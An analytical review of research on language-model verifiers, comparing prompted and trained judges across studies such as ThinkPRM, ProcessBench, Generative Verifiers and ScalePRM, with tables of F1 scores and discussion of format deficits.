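|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.33 | 11.67 | 16.33 | 14.00 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.67 | 18.00 | 28.00 | 55.67 |
| Logical deduction | 6.00 | 6.67 | 38.00 | 12.00 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.00 | 22.00 | 21.67 | 23.67 |
| Dyck languages | 33.57 | 10.98 | 14.36 | 17.91 |
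| Average | 25.1 | 13.9 | 23.7 | 24.7 |

The paper compares Otter only with Unicorn given the whole-solution prompt. Otter does better on four of the five tasks and slightly worse on logical deduction, where it gets 18 of 300 answers right and Unicorn gets 20. But the prompt made Unicorn a very poor judge. It approved every flawless solution on four of the tasks, and on every task it located the mistake in at most 6% of the flawed solutions. In word sorting, Unicorn scored 11.67%, while always answering "no mistake" would have scored 11.3%.

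Otter judged one step at a time, so the fairer comparison is with Unicorn answering yes or no for each step. Otter still wins the same four tasks, but it now loses logical deduction by 32 points, and its average lead shrinks from about 11 points to less than 1.5. Most of its apparent advantage came from how the researchers had prompted the larger model. This supports the view that Unicorn had a format deficit, since a different prompt raised its average almost to that of the trained Otter. Both scored well below GPT-4, which averaged 52.9% with the yes-or-no prompt and no judgment training.

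The training was also substantial. When Dyck languages was the held-out task, the training data came from the other four tasks and contained 1,200 solutions, with about 9,000 steps in total. The best version of Otter had trained for 10,000 updates on 32 steps each, or about 35 passes through the data.

Otter succeeded on tasks it had not trained on. Practice at sorting words and doing sums can't have taught it facts about nested brackets, so it must have learned something more general. It may have learned how to check a step, or it may have learned a cue, because every solution came from Unicorn in the same numbered format, and Tyen and colleagues labelled all the steps after a first mistake as wrong. Late steps were therefore labelled wrong more often than early ones, and a model can learn this pattern without checking anything.

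A separate test suggests that Unicorn could do many of the steps it failed to check. When given the location of the first mistake, it rewrote the solution from that step onward and corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%.

### Verdicts written as text

A discriminative verifier's output is unlike anything a language model produces in pretraining. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to give verdicts in words. If the unfamiliar format is the problem, this should help, because the model can judge a solution the same way it answers any other question.

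In the simplest version, the prompt contains a problem *x*, a solution *y* and the question *I*, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. The verifier's score for a solution is the probability it gives to "Yes":

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The verifier also trains on writing correct solutions itself. The combined loss is

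L = L_verify + λ · L_solve

where both terms are the ordinary next-word prediction loss, and λ sets the weight of solving. It was 1/3 for word tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K. Including some solving improved the verdicts on every task, and including too much made them worse. Cobbe and colleagues had likewise found that their verifiers did better when they also trained on predicting the text of solutions. The gain makes the result harder to interpret, because part of a verifier's improvement may come from becoming a better solver rather than from practice at judging.

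The stronger version writes a verification chain *v* before its verdict. Chains can contain errors, so the verifier writes K = 32 of them for each solution and averages the results:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, I)

To train this version for GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model, write example chains. They put a reference solution that reached the correct answer in Gemini's prompt, then kept only the chains with the right verdict. Filtering alone would not have been enough, since a model that guesses is right half the time. The verifier never saw the reference solutions, in training or in testing.

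The amount of training was far from a little:

- For joining the last letters of a list of words, about 50,000 labelled solutions.
- For sorting words alphabetically, about 100,000.
- For GSM8K, up to 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, or at most 230,000, often with several chains each.

Training ran for 300,000 updates of 64 examples each, about 19 million in all, though the researchers kept the version that did best on held-out problems. The step-level verifiers in the next experiment trained on 1,000 chains.

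### Best-of-N gains and verdict accuracy

On the two word tasks, choosing among samples with a trained verifier raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. The verifier was Gemma 2B, a small open model that also wrote the solutions and served as the prompted judge. In this rare comparison of one model with and without training, the trained version did better. Gemma 2B could solve very few of these problems, so its judging improved far more than its solving skill would suggest. A program wrote the training chains, which laid out a complete checking method, including spelling each word letter by letter. For these tasks, training seems to have taught the model a procedure it did not already use.

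On GSM8K, the verifier was Gemma-2 9B and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions. Gemini solved 73% of problems with one attempt, and choosing among its attempts with the verifier raised this to 93.4%. The same verifier had never trained on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, yet it raised Gemini's score there from 28% to 44.6% when it chose among 32 solutions. It also improved results on the mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

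| MMLU subject | One answer | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier with chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

This transfer is the best evidence in the paper for the out-of-distribution explanation. Grade-school word problems contain no abstract algebra, so the verifier must have relied on knowledge it already had. However, a discriminative verifier with the same grade-school training achieved most of the improvement. It gained 22.6 points in high-school mathematics, and chains added another 1.3. Giving verdicts in words helped most on the hardest subjects, but only by about 3 points. Without chains, the generative verifier only matched or slightly beat the discriminative one, so the familiar format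 did little by itself.

All of these figures measure selection. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often verifiers classified a single solution correctly, but they show the results only as curves. On MATH, accuracy rose with the size of the verifier from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and generative verifiers were more accurate than discriminative ones at every size. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem, from 8 to 32, and with the number of chains per solution. They suspect that several chains for one solution help because each contains different mistakes, so the verifier is less likely to learn any one of them.

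Even with thousands of problems and tens of thousands of labelled solutions, more data still helped the verifier. A model that only needed to learn the form of a verdict should have stopped improving long before this point. The extra chains added no new problems or labels, so the verifier must have learned to write better reasoning.

### Trained Gemma and prompted Gemini

Gemma verifiers of 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters all beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as a prompted judge on GSM8K, although Gemini was the more capable model and wrote 32 reasoning chains per solution. Gemini had also written the chains that the verifiers were trained on, so it could produce that kind of reasoning under the right conditions. Because the verifiers beat their own teacher, their success is harder to attribute to learning from a stronger model.

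Those conditions included a reference solution, which Gemini did not have when it served as the judge. The trained verifier, Gemma, learned to work without one. In the sample outputs, it writes "Expected Answer" under each step, fills in its own calculation, and compares that with the step. Gemini's judge prompt told it to verify step by step but did not suggest this method, so some of the gap may again be due to the prompt.

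The trained generative verifier's chains sometimes contain errors even when the verdict is correct. One problem asks what percentage of her working time a songwriter spent editing, if she edited for 90 minutes out of 7.5 hours. The solution divides 90 by 7.5 and gives 12%. The generative verifier's chain correctly marks this as wrong because the minutes should be converted to hours, which makes the answer 20%. But it also marks the previous step as wrong for not converting the minutes, although that step had already converted them. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.84, while the generative verifier's chains averaged 0.25.

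The comparison with Gemini also depends on Best-of-N, which measures how well a verifier ranks solutions. Zhang and colleagues took the majority verdict from Gemini's 32 chains, but averaged the probability of "Yes" over Gemma's. Majority verdicts can leave many solutions tied, which almost never happens with averaged probabilities. Gemma could therefore have picked better solutions even if Gemini's verdicts were about as accurate. It would have been a cleaner test to fine-tune Gemini on its own filtered chains and score it the same way as Gemma.

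### The handicap of judging one's own answers

Both comparisons have another problem. Unicorn judged its own solutions, as did Gemini on GSM8K, while Otter and Gemma judged solutions from a different model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much this matters. They tested 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, and had prompted models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. Their measure is *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. With *θ* as the share of answers that are correct, and *s* and *α* as the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

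gain = θs / (θs + (1 − θ)α) − θ

A judge that accepts every answer has a gain of zero. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. The gain is 11.6 points if the judge also accepts 50% of the wrong answers, but only 3.5 points if it accepts 80% of them.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers produced by themselves or by models in the same family. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a clear verdict, so unusable verdicts don't explain this weakness.

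Part of the reason may be that newer models check their work as they solve problems, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation applies less well to Unicorn and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older still, and the handicap may have been smaller for them. Even so, a prompted model from another family would have been a fairer comparison for Otter and Gemma. GPT-4, one such model, scored about twice as high as Otter.

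### Judging against counting

Unicorn, GPT-3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are long out of date, and prompted judges have since become much better. More recently, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested whether the judgment of a model not trained to judge adds anything to a method that requires no judgment. Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were used, and each model wrote eight solutions to a problem, then chose the one it judged most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared this choice with the most common answer among the eight solutions, using 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH.

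Both methods use the same solutions, so they can differ only where the model rejects the most common answer. The last two columns count the problems that exactly one method got right, based on the percentages in the paper.

| Model and problems | Model chooses | Most common answer | Difference in points (95% interval) | Only the model right | Only the count right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) | 2 | 14 |
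| 1.5B, MATH | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) | 2 | 4 |

Counting did better in all six cases, although at 7 billion parameters the difference could be due to chance. Mirzaei argues that the judging deficit appears to vanish as models grow only because the larger model agrees with the majority more often. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rejected the most common answer 30 times and the 7-billion-parameter model 8 times. In the 11 cases where the largest model rejected the most common answer and either that answer or the model's own choice was right, the model was right 3 times. Eleven cases are too few to establish a trend, but they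 give no sign that judging was about to overtake counting.

Some of the failure looks like difficulty with the task's format. The smallest model chose the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time, whatever the problem. When asked in a separate test whether its own answer was correct, it said yes on every problem. The prompt also told models to reply with only the number of the best solution, so they had no room to reason before choosing. Mirzaei acknowledges that prompting models to score each solution separately might work better.

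The results at 7 billion parameters also depend on which problems are counted. Mirzaei compared each method with voting that used the same number of generated tokens. For the model's choice, that again meant voting over about eight solutions, but from a separate pool. On MATH, the model's choice was 2.4 points behind voting. After excluding problems where any method ran out of space before giving an answer, it was 2.7 points ahead, a statistically significant lead. The excluded problems were longer and harder, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

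Mirzaei concludes that verifiers help because of their training rather than the act of verifying. Mirzaei's experiment involved no training, so this conclusion depends on a comparison with *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), in which another group found that a trained verifier of about 7 billion parameters does beat majority voting. The two studies differ in more than training, and the prompt or the choice of problems could explain part of the gap between their results.

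The Gemma verifiers also beat majority voting over the same solutions, but they used far more computation. Choosing among 32 solutions with 32 chains each takes 1,024 verification chains per problem, while counting the answers takes none. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well voting would do with the same amount of computation. Mirzaei's experiment suggests a test that needs less computation. A researcher could train one of the Qwen models to judge, give it the same stored solutions, and see whether it is now right more than half the time when it overrules the majority.

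## One thousand verification chains: the ThinkPRM experiment

The closest published test of the out-of-distribution explanation compares the same models before and after brief judgment training. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how well four open reasoning models judged solutions to mathematics problems with prompting alone, then trained each model on 1,000 verification chains and tested it again. They also counted the outputs without a usable verdict, so we can estimate how much of the gain came from reducing that part of the format deficit.

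Three of the models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, are R1-Distill-Qwen models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the written reasoning of its larger model R1. The fourth is QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. All four had therefore been trained in long reasoning, including the self-correction that Tsui found to be common in long-reasoning data, before they were trained on the 1,000 chains. Khalifa and colleagues call the resulting models ThinkPRM. PRM stands for process reward model, a verifier that judges each step of a solution.

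### ProcessBench and two kinds of F1

The test solutions came from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. A judge must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is often unclear whether they are right. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the next step may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number.

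Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same result. They discarded about 30% of solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of those that are hardest to judge. The researchers gave the experts reference solutions because they hesitated to judge when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so people can evidently have a knowledge deficit in judging too.

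ProcessBench combines two accuracies into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 · a_flawed · a_sound / (a_flawed + a_sound)

Here a_flawed is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and a_sound is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. A judge that approves everything scores 0, and one that gets 90% of sound solutions and 30% of flawed ones right scores 45%.

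Khalifa and colleagues used the two hardest parts of the benchmark, which contain 1,000 solutions to OlympiadBench problems and 1,000 to Omni-MATH problems. Final answers in these parts are a poor guide to whether the steps are correct, because 32.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step, as do 51.8% of those in Omni-MATH.

The F1 in the ThinkPRM paper appears to be a different and easier measure than ProcessBench's. The prompt for the judges asks only whether the solution is correct, and the paper reports that random guessing scores 39.1% on OlympiadBench and 32.7% on Omni-MATH. If the paper had combined yes-or-no accuracies as ProcessBench does, a coin flip would score 50%. The usual classification F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of approved solutions that are sound and the share of sound solutions that the judge approves. A coin flip scores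 40.4% and 32.5% on that measure, close to the reported figures. ThinkPRM's scores are therefore comparable with each other, but probably not with ProcessBench scores in other papers.

### How the prompted judges failed

Many of the prompted judges' failures had little to do with mathematics. Some outputs gave the verdict in the wrong format. In others, the model tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to the model's training. Others never reached a verdict because the model kept trying new ways to check the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of space. In one output, QwQ repeatedly restated the same garbled version of the problem.

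An output from the 14-billion-parameter model shows how a judge can find an error and still fail. The solution under review computes a continued fraction in 16 steps. The model finds that step 6 adds terms that don't belong, and concludes that everything from there on is flawed. It could have answered "no" at that point. Instead it computes the value itself and correctly gets √2. It then makes a mistake in a numerical check, gets about 2.414, and repeatedly tries to reconcile the two numbers without success.

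The same model also gave a usable but wrong verdict after raising sensible doubts. When checking a geometry solution, it labeled one step "hand-wavy" and flagged another as a possible misstatement, then approved the solution "with some reservations". It found the weak points but seems to have lacked a standard for how strictly to judge them.

Long chains were usually inaccurate. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate chains were typically under 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate chains varied widely in length, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, where many showed looping or overthinking.

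Changing a few words in the prompt's instruction also moved F1 by up to 3 to 4 points in some cases, and larger changes moved it much further.

### The recipe

The training material came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave QwQ these solutions, some of them incomplete, and told it to critique each step and mark it correct or incorrect. They sampled four chains for each solution and kept a chain only if

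- it contained a readable verdict on every step,
- all of those verdicts matched the human labels, and
- it was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

They stopped at 1,000 chains, roughly balanced between sound and flawed solutions. The chains cover 869 different problems and 8,099 labelled steps, and average 1,037 tokens. PRM800K supplied only labels, so QwQ wrote all the reasoning in the chains. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some of this reasoning may be wrong even where the verdicts are right.

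Training with LoRA on a single GPU took 1.5 hours for the 14-billion-parameter model and 4.5 hours for QwQ. Training all the weights of the two smaller models took about half an hour and two hours on four GPUs. The 14-billion-parameter model went through the chains three times in batches of 16, for about 190 updates, compared with 300,000 for the generative verifiers that Zhang and colleagues had trained.

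### Scores before and after training

All four models improved substantially. The arrows show each figure before and after training, in percent:

| Model | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | Unusable verdicts, OlympiadBench | Unusable verdicts, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 51.4 → 1.4 | 55.1 → 2.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 18.2 → 1.1 | 20.9 → 1.4 |
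| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 13.3 → 2.3 | 18.6 → 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 7.9 → 15.1 | 10.9 → 7.9 |

The smallest model gained over 70 points, and unusable verdicts nearly disappeared in three of the four models. These results are less closely connected than they seem, although both look as if training fixed a format deficit.

The split of accuracy into the share of usable verdicts and their quality can be applied here as an approximation. It assumes that unusable verdicts count as failures, that they are equally common for sound and flawed solutions, and that F1 falls in proportion to them. That proportion would be exact for ProcessBench's own F1 and is rough for the usual one. Averaged over the two sets of problems, the gains then divide as follows:

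| Model | Total gain in F1 | Gain from more usable verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 70.8 | 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 28.5 | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 20.1 | −1.2 |

Giving a verdict more often explains most of the gain only for the 14-billion-parameter model. Even there, its share of the gain may be overestimated, because the solutions on which a judge gave no verdict were probably harder than average.

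It explains very little for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because most of the usable verdicts were bad too. The model scored 5%, far below guessing. Under the usual definition of F1, a score that low means it approved only about 3% of the sound solutions. Flipping a coin would have raised the score by about 31 points, and approving everything would have raised it by about 39, without the model learning any mathematics. The rejections look like a bad habit rather than evidence of how well the model could tell sound solutions from flawed ones, so a large part of the 70-point gain is still due to format in a broad sense. The remaining 30 to 40 points required the model to make that distinction.

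QwQ's starting score of 50.6% on OlympiadBench also needs careful interpretation, because a judge would get the same score on the usual F1 by approving every solution.

The trained 14-billion-parameter model did more than check final answers. Many solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step, so a judge that approved every solution with the right final answer, and no others, would score about 81% on OlympiadBench and 65% on Omni-MATH by the usual F1. It would score 86% and 79% if F1 combined its yes-or-no accuracies on correct and flawed solutions, as ProcessBench does. The trained model's scores of 87.3% and 85.7% are higher than the judge's on either measure, so it must have rejected many flawed solutions whose final answers were right. When Sun, Yeo and colleagues deliberately damaged solutions, they found that reasoning models missed this type of error.

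After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter model and QwQ, although QwQ is about twenty times its size. If capacity had been the limit, the larger models should have scored higher. But differences in training complicate this comparison. Khalifa and colleagues found QwQ hard to train with LoRA and expect that training all its weights would have removed most of its unusable verdicts, but they lacked the computing power to try.

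The paper does not report how many of the Olympiad problems these models could solve themselves, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their solving and judging skill the training closed.

### What a better prompt achieves

Two of the models also judged with other instructions before any training. The main instruction requested a critique of each step and then a single yes or no. A second told the model to look for the first wrong step before giving its yes or no, and a third required a separate verdict on every step. These are averages over the two sets of problems, in percent:

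| Judge | QwQ, F1 | QwQ, unusable | 14B, F1 | 14B, unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single yes or no | 53.1 | 5.6 or 9.4 | 70.3 | 16.0 |
| Untrained, find the first wrong step | 67.2 | 17.6 | 77.2 | 17.5 |
| Untrained, verdict on every step | 38.4 | 7.8 | 72.4 | 14.7 |
| Trained on 1,000 chains | 73.2 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 2.3 |

(The paper gives two different rates of unusable verdicts for QwQ on Omni-MATH with the first instruction, 10.9% and 3.2%, hence the two averages.)

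Telling QwQ to look for the first wrong step raised its score by 14 points, about 70% of the gain from training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the same instruction produced about 40% of the gain. Training added only 6 points over the best of the three prompts for QwQ and 9 for the smaller model, much less than in the headline comparison.

Most of what remained may have come from unusable verdicts. With the best instruction, both models gave no usable verdict on more than one solution in six. Dividing each score by its share of usable verdicts, as before, puts the prompted QwQ at about 82% and the trained one at about 83%. The same calculation puts the prompted 14-billion-parameter model at 93%, above the trained model's 89%, probably because the prompted model's unusable verdicts fell on the hardest solutions and left easier ones to be scored. Forcing the prompted judges to give a verdict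 on every ProcessBench solution would have settled the matter. Khalifa and colleagues already had a way to do this. For choosing among answers, they appended "Is the solution correct?" to the trained verifier's chain and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

These results are good evidence for the out-of-distribution explanation. An instruction contains no mathematics, so any ability it brings out was already in the model. The instruction that worked worst for QwQ was also the one used to generate the training chains. With it, QwQ judged barely better than chance, and after training on the best of those chains it scored 73%.

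### What more chains and better labels added

To test whether more training data would help, Khalifa and colleagues collected 65,000 verification chains in the same way and trained the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models on them for one pass. Both models then chose better answers in Best-of-N on 100 MATH problems, but the larger training set made them somewhat worse as verifiers outside mathematics.

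Learning the format alone doesn't easily explain that combination. Practice with a format should help in every subject or stop helping, but these models got better at one subject and worse at others. They were probably learning what errors look like in solutions to problems from MATH, which supplied both the training and the test questions. But this evidence comes only from Best-of-N, so it doesn't show how much more accurate individual verdicts became.

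Another comparison tested a looser filter. The strict filter kept a chain only if every step verdict matched the human label, which left 65,000 chains. The looser one kept any chain whose last verdict agreed with whether the solution's final answer was right, which left 128,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the smaller set.

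Both sets of chains teach the same format, so the difference must come from what the chains contain. The comparison works a little like a control with random labels, except that the loose filter's errors aren't random. Of the MATH solutions in ProcessBench with a correct final answer, 18.8% have a wrong step. If the training solutions are similar, the loose filter keeps chains that miss such a step and throws out chains that catch it and end with "incorrect". Training on the kept chains then teaches the model to judge by the final answer. The strict labels may have selected for the habit of checking each step instead, without teaching the model any new mathematics.

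A comparison with discriminative verifiers also suggests that new knowledge was not the main cause. Khalifa and colleagues trained the same base models to output only a number for each step, using all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions. The generative verifiers, trained with about 8,000 labels, scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. If the models had mainly lacked facts or methods that only the labels could supply, the verifier with nearly 90 times as many labels should have done better. The generative verifier's advantage was that it could write out its reasoning, which these base models had already practised at length.

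### QwQ as its own teacher

The three smaller models learned from chains written by QwQ, a larger model, so some of their improvement could be knowledge passed on from it. QwQ's own result is easier to interpret because it wrote every chain it trained on, and human labels served only to filter them.

Those labels contained little information. Of the 8,099 steps, 92.3% were labelled correct, so each label carried at most about 0.39 bits on average. Together the labels come to about 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is too little to teach the model much mathematics. The model might also have learned from the solutions, which were new text, but the MATH problems they solve are mostly easier than the Olympiad problems in the test.

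QwQ's unusable verdicts also did not become rarer on average, so its 20-point gain must come from better verdicts. It could already write chains that matched the human labels on every step, and training made it do so more often. QwQ therefore seems to have had the broader kind of format deficit, where a model fails to use an ability it already has. The gain from a better instruction also supports this.

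The filter could select only chains for solutions that QwQ judged correctly within four attempts, so training may have made QwQ more reliable on problems it could already judge without helping it on the rest. F1 rose only to 73%, and nobody has shown whether the remaining errors come from missing knowledge, limited reasoning or QwQ's continued trouble giving a verdict.

### Transfer to physics and code

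To see whether training on mathematics helped elsewhere, Khalifa and colleagues used the verifiers in Best-of-N on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Other models wrote the answers.

The generative verifier beat the discriminative one by 8 points in physics, when choosing among 32 answers, and by 4.5 points in programming. These margins amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems, so they are suggestive at best. The 1,000 chains contain no physics or code, so whatever the verifier knew about either subject came from earlier training. The results suggest that written reasoning carries over to new subjects better than a learned score does. But because both verifiers were trained to judge, the comparison doesn't measure how much that training added to what the model could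 already do in physics from a prompt.

A test on 200 Omni-MATH problems compared the trained verifier with the prompted one when both had more time to reason. After each verdict, the researchers made the verifier continue with a phrase such as "Let me double check". The trained verifier made good use of the extra tokens, while the prompted one got worse after 16,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, the trained verifier was ahead by 7.2 points. So training also seems to have taught the model to recheck solutions without its judgments getting worse.

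### Larger training sets and cheaper labels

Three related projects used ProcessBench's own F1, which requires the judge to find the first wrong step. All used far more than 1,000 examples, and none had people label the steps. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers that write their reasoning and check calculations by writing and running short programs. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a discriminative verifier using only final answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced human labels with a model's own votes. The scores below are averages over all four parts of ProcessBench, in percent.

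| Verifier | Base model | Training examples | Source of the step labels | Prompted F1 | Trained F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 23,000 | Final answers, checked by QwQ-32B | – | 75.2 |
| FreePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | up to 445,000 | Final answers | 19.9 | 53.0 |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63,000 | Votes by Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 67.5 |
| ScalePRM, self-labelled | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63,000 | Votes by the base model | 52.2 | 65.1 |

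GenPRM estimates whether a step is right by having a model complete the solution many times from that point. If the chance of reaching the correct answer falls below 80% of what it was before the step, the step counts as wrong. QwQ-32B then judges the same steps in writing, and Zhao and colleagues discard about half of the solutions because the two methods disagree on them.

The most useful comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the reasoning, which gave only a yes or no for each step. It scored 60.0%, compared with 75.2% for the version trained with the reasoning. Both versions learned the format of a verdict, so learning that format can't explain the 15-point difference. Either the model needed to reason before judging, or it learned something from QwQ-32B's reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Size mattered more here than in ThinkPRM.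 The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 57.3% and the 32-billion-parameter version 77.6%. This pattern suggests that the smallest model has a capacity deficit that 23,000 examples did not remove.

FreePRM started from a model with a large evaluation deficit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 83.6% of the problems in MATH-500, according to Rahman and colleagues, but scored only 25.7% when prompted to judge solutions to MATH problems. To train it as a verifier, Sun, Liu and colleagues labelled every step of a solution as right if the final answer was right and as wrong otherwise. Many of these labels are false, so they gave the verifier a third option, "buffer", so that it didn't have to call a doubtful step right or wrong. They also gave extra weight to the last step, whose label is the most reliable.

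Training raised the model's score on MATH solutions to 58.8%, and its average from 19.9% to 53.0%. A verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained from the same base model on the human labels in PRM800K averaged only slightly higher, at 56.5%. This suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on accurate step labels. One fifth of the data was enough to reach 49.1%, although that is still tens of thousands of solutions if the whole source dataset was used. Scores did not rise steadily with more data, and those with 40%, 60% and 80% of it were all lower than with one fifth.

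The training method made a big difference. A verifier can satisfy FreePRM's training objective by always choosing the buffer, so Sun, Liu and colleagues made the buffer count only some of the time, at random. When trained on the same fifth of the data without this random factor or the extra weight on the last step, the verifier reached only 28.5%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports a very low F1 for a verifier trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. A researcher who had tried only the 28.5% version of FreePRM might have concluded that the model could not judge, although the same solutions and labels were enough for 49.1%.

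ScalePRM offers another case of a model learning from itself. In the main version, Qwen3-32B judges each solution 16 times, the majority decides whether each step is right, and one of the chains that agrees with the majority at every step becomes a training example. Rahman and colleagues then repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writing the solutions, judging them and training on the results, without correct answers, human labels or a larger model. The model's F1 rose from 52.2% to 65.1%. When it trained on a single judgment of each solution instead of a majority vote, it still reached 61.8%.

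This process could not have supplied new facts, so the gain from self-labelled data is strong evidence that the model had been judging below its ability. Voting accounts for only 3.3 of the 12.9 points, and the first 9.6 came from the model imitating its own ordinary judgments. However, the prompt probably accounts for some of those 9.6 points. The model generated its training data with a prompt that included two worked examples of how to check a solution, while the untrained score appears to come from ProcessBench's standard prompt. Testing the untrained model with those examples would show how much of the improvement required training.

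## Training to solve against training to verify

The models in the ThinkPRM and ScalePRM experiments got better at judging after being trained to judge, but neither experiment tested whether training them to solve problems would have done the same. The out-of-distribution explanation predicts that it would not, because a model trained to solve problems still rarely gives verdicts. If models instead judge badly because they are weak at mathematics, training them to solve problems should help about as much as training them to judge.

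Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the same sizes Mirzaei tested. They trained two copies of each by reinforcement learning, rewarding one only for solving problems and the other only for judging solutions it had written itself.

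### One model, two rewards

Chen and colleagues trained both copies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes a group of eight outputs for each prompt, and each output earns a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The *advantage* of an output is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight verdicts are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can therefore only reinforce what the model already does some of the time, so it is better suited to bringing out an ability than to supplying missing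 facts.

The solving copy practised on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The judging copy used the same problems, but each training step was more complicated:

1. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labelled them right or wrong by their final answers.
2. The researchers discarded solutions that were malformed, too long or without a single final answer, along with every problem that the model had failed eight times out of eight.
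3. They picked 128 of the remaining solutions, spread over many problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
4. The model judged each of these solutions eight times and earned a reward for every verdict that matched the label.

Balancing correct and incorrect solutions matters because a model's solutions tend to be mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. Without balancing, the judging copy could have earned most of the reward by rejecting everything at first and approving everything later, instead of the half that either strategy earns on a balanced set.

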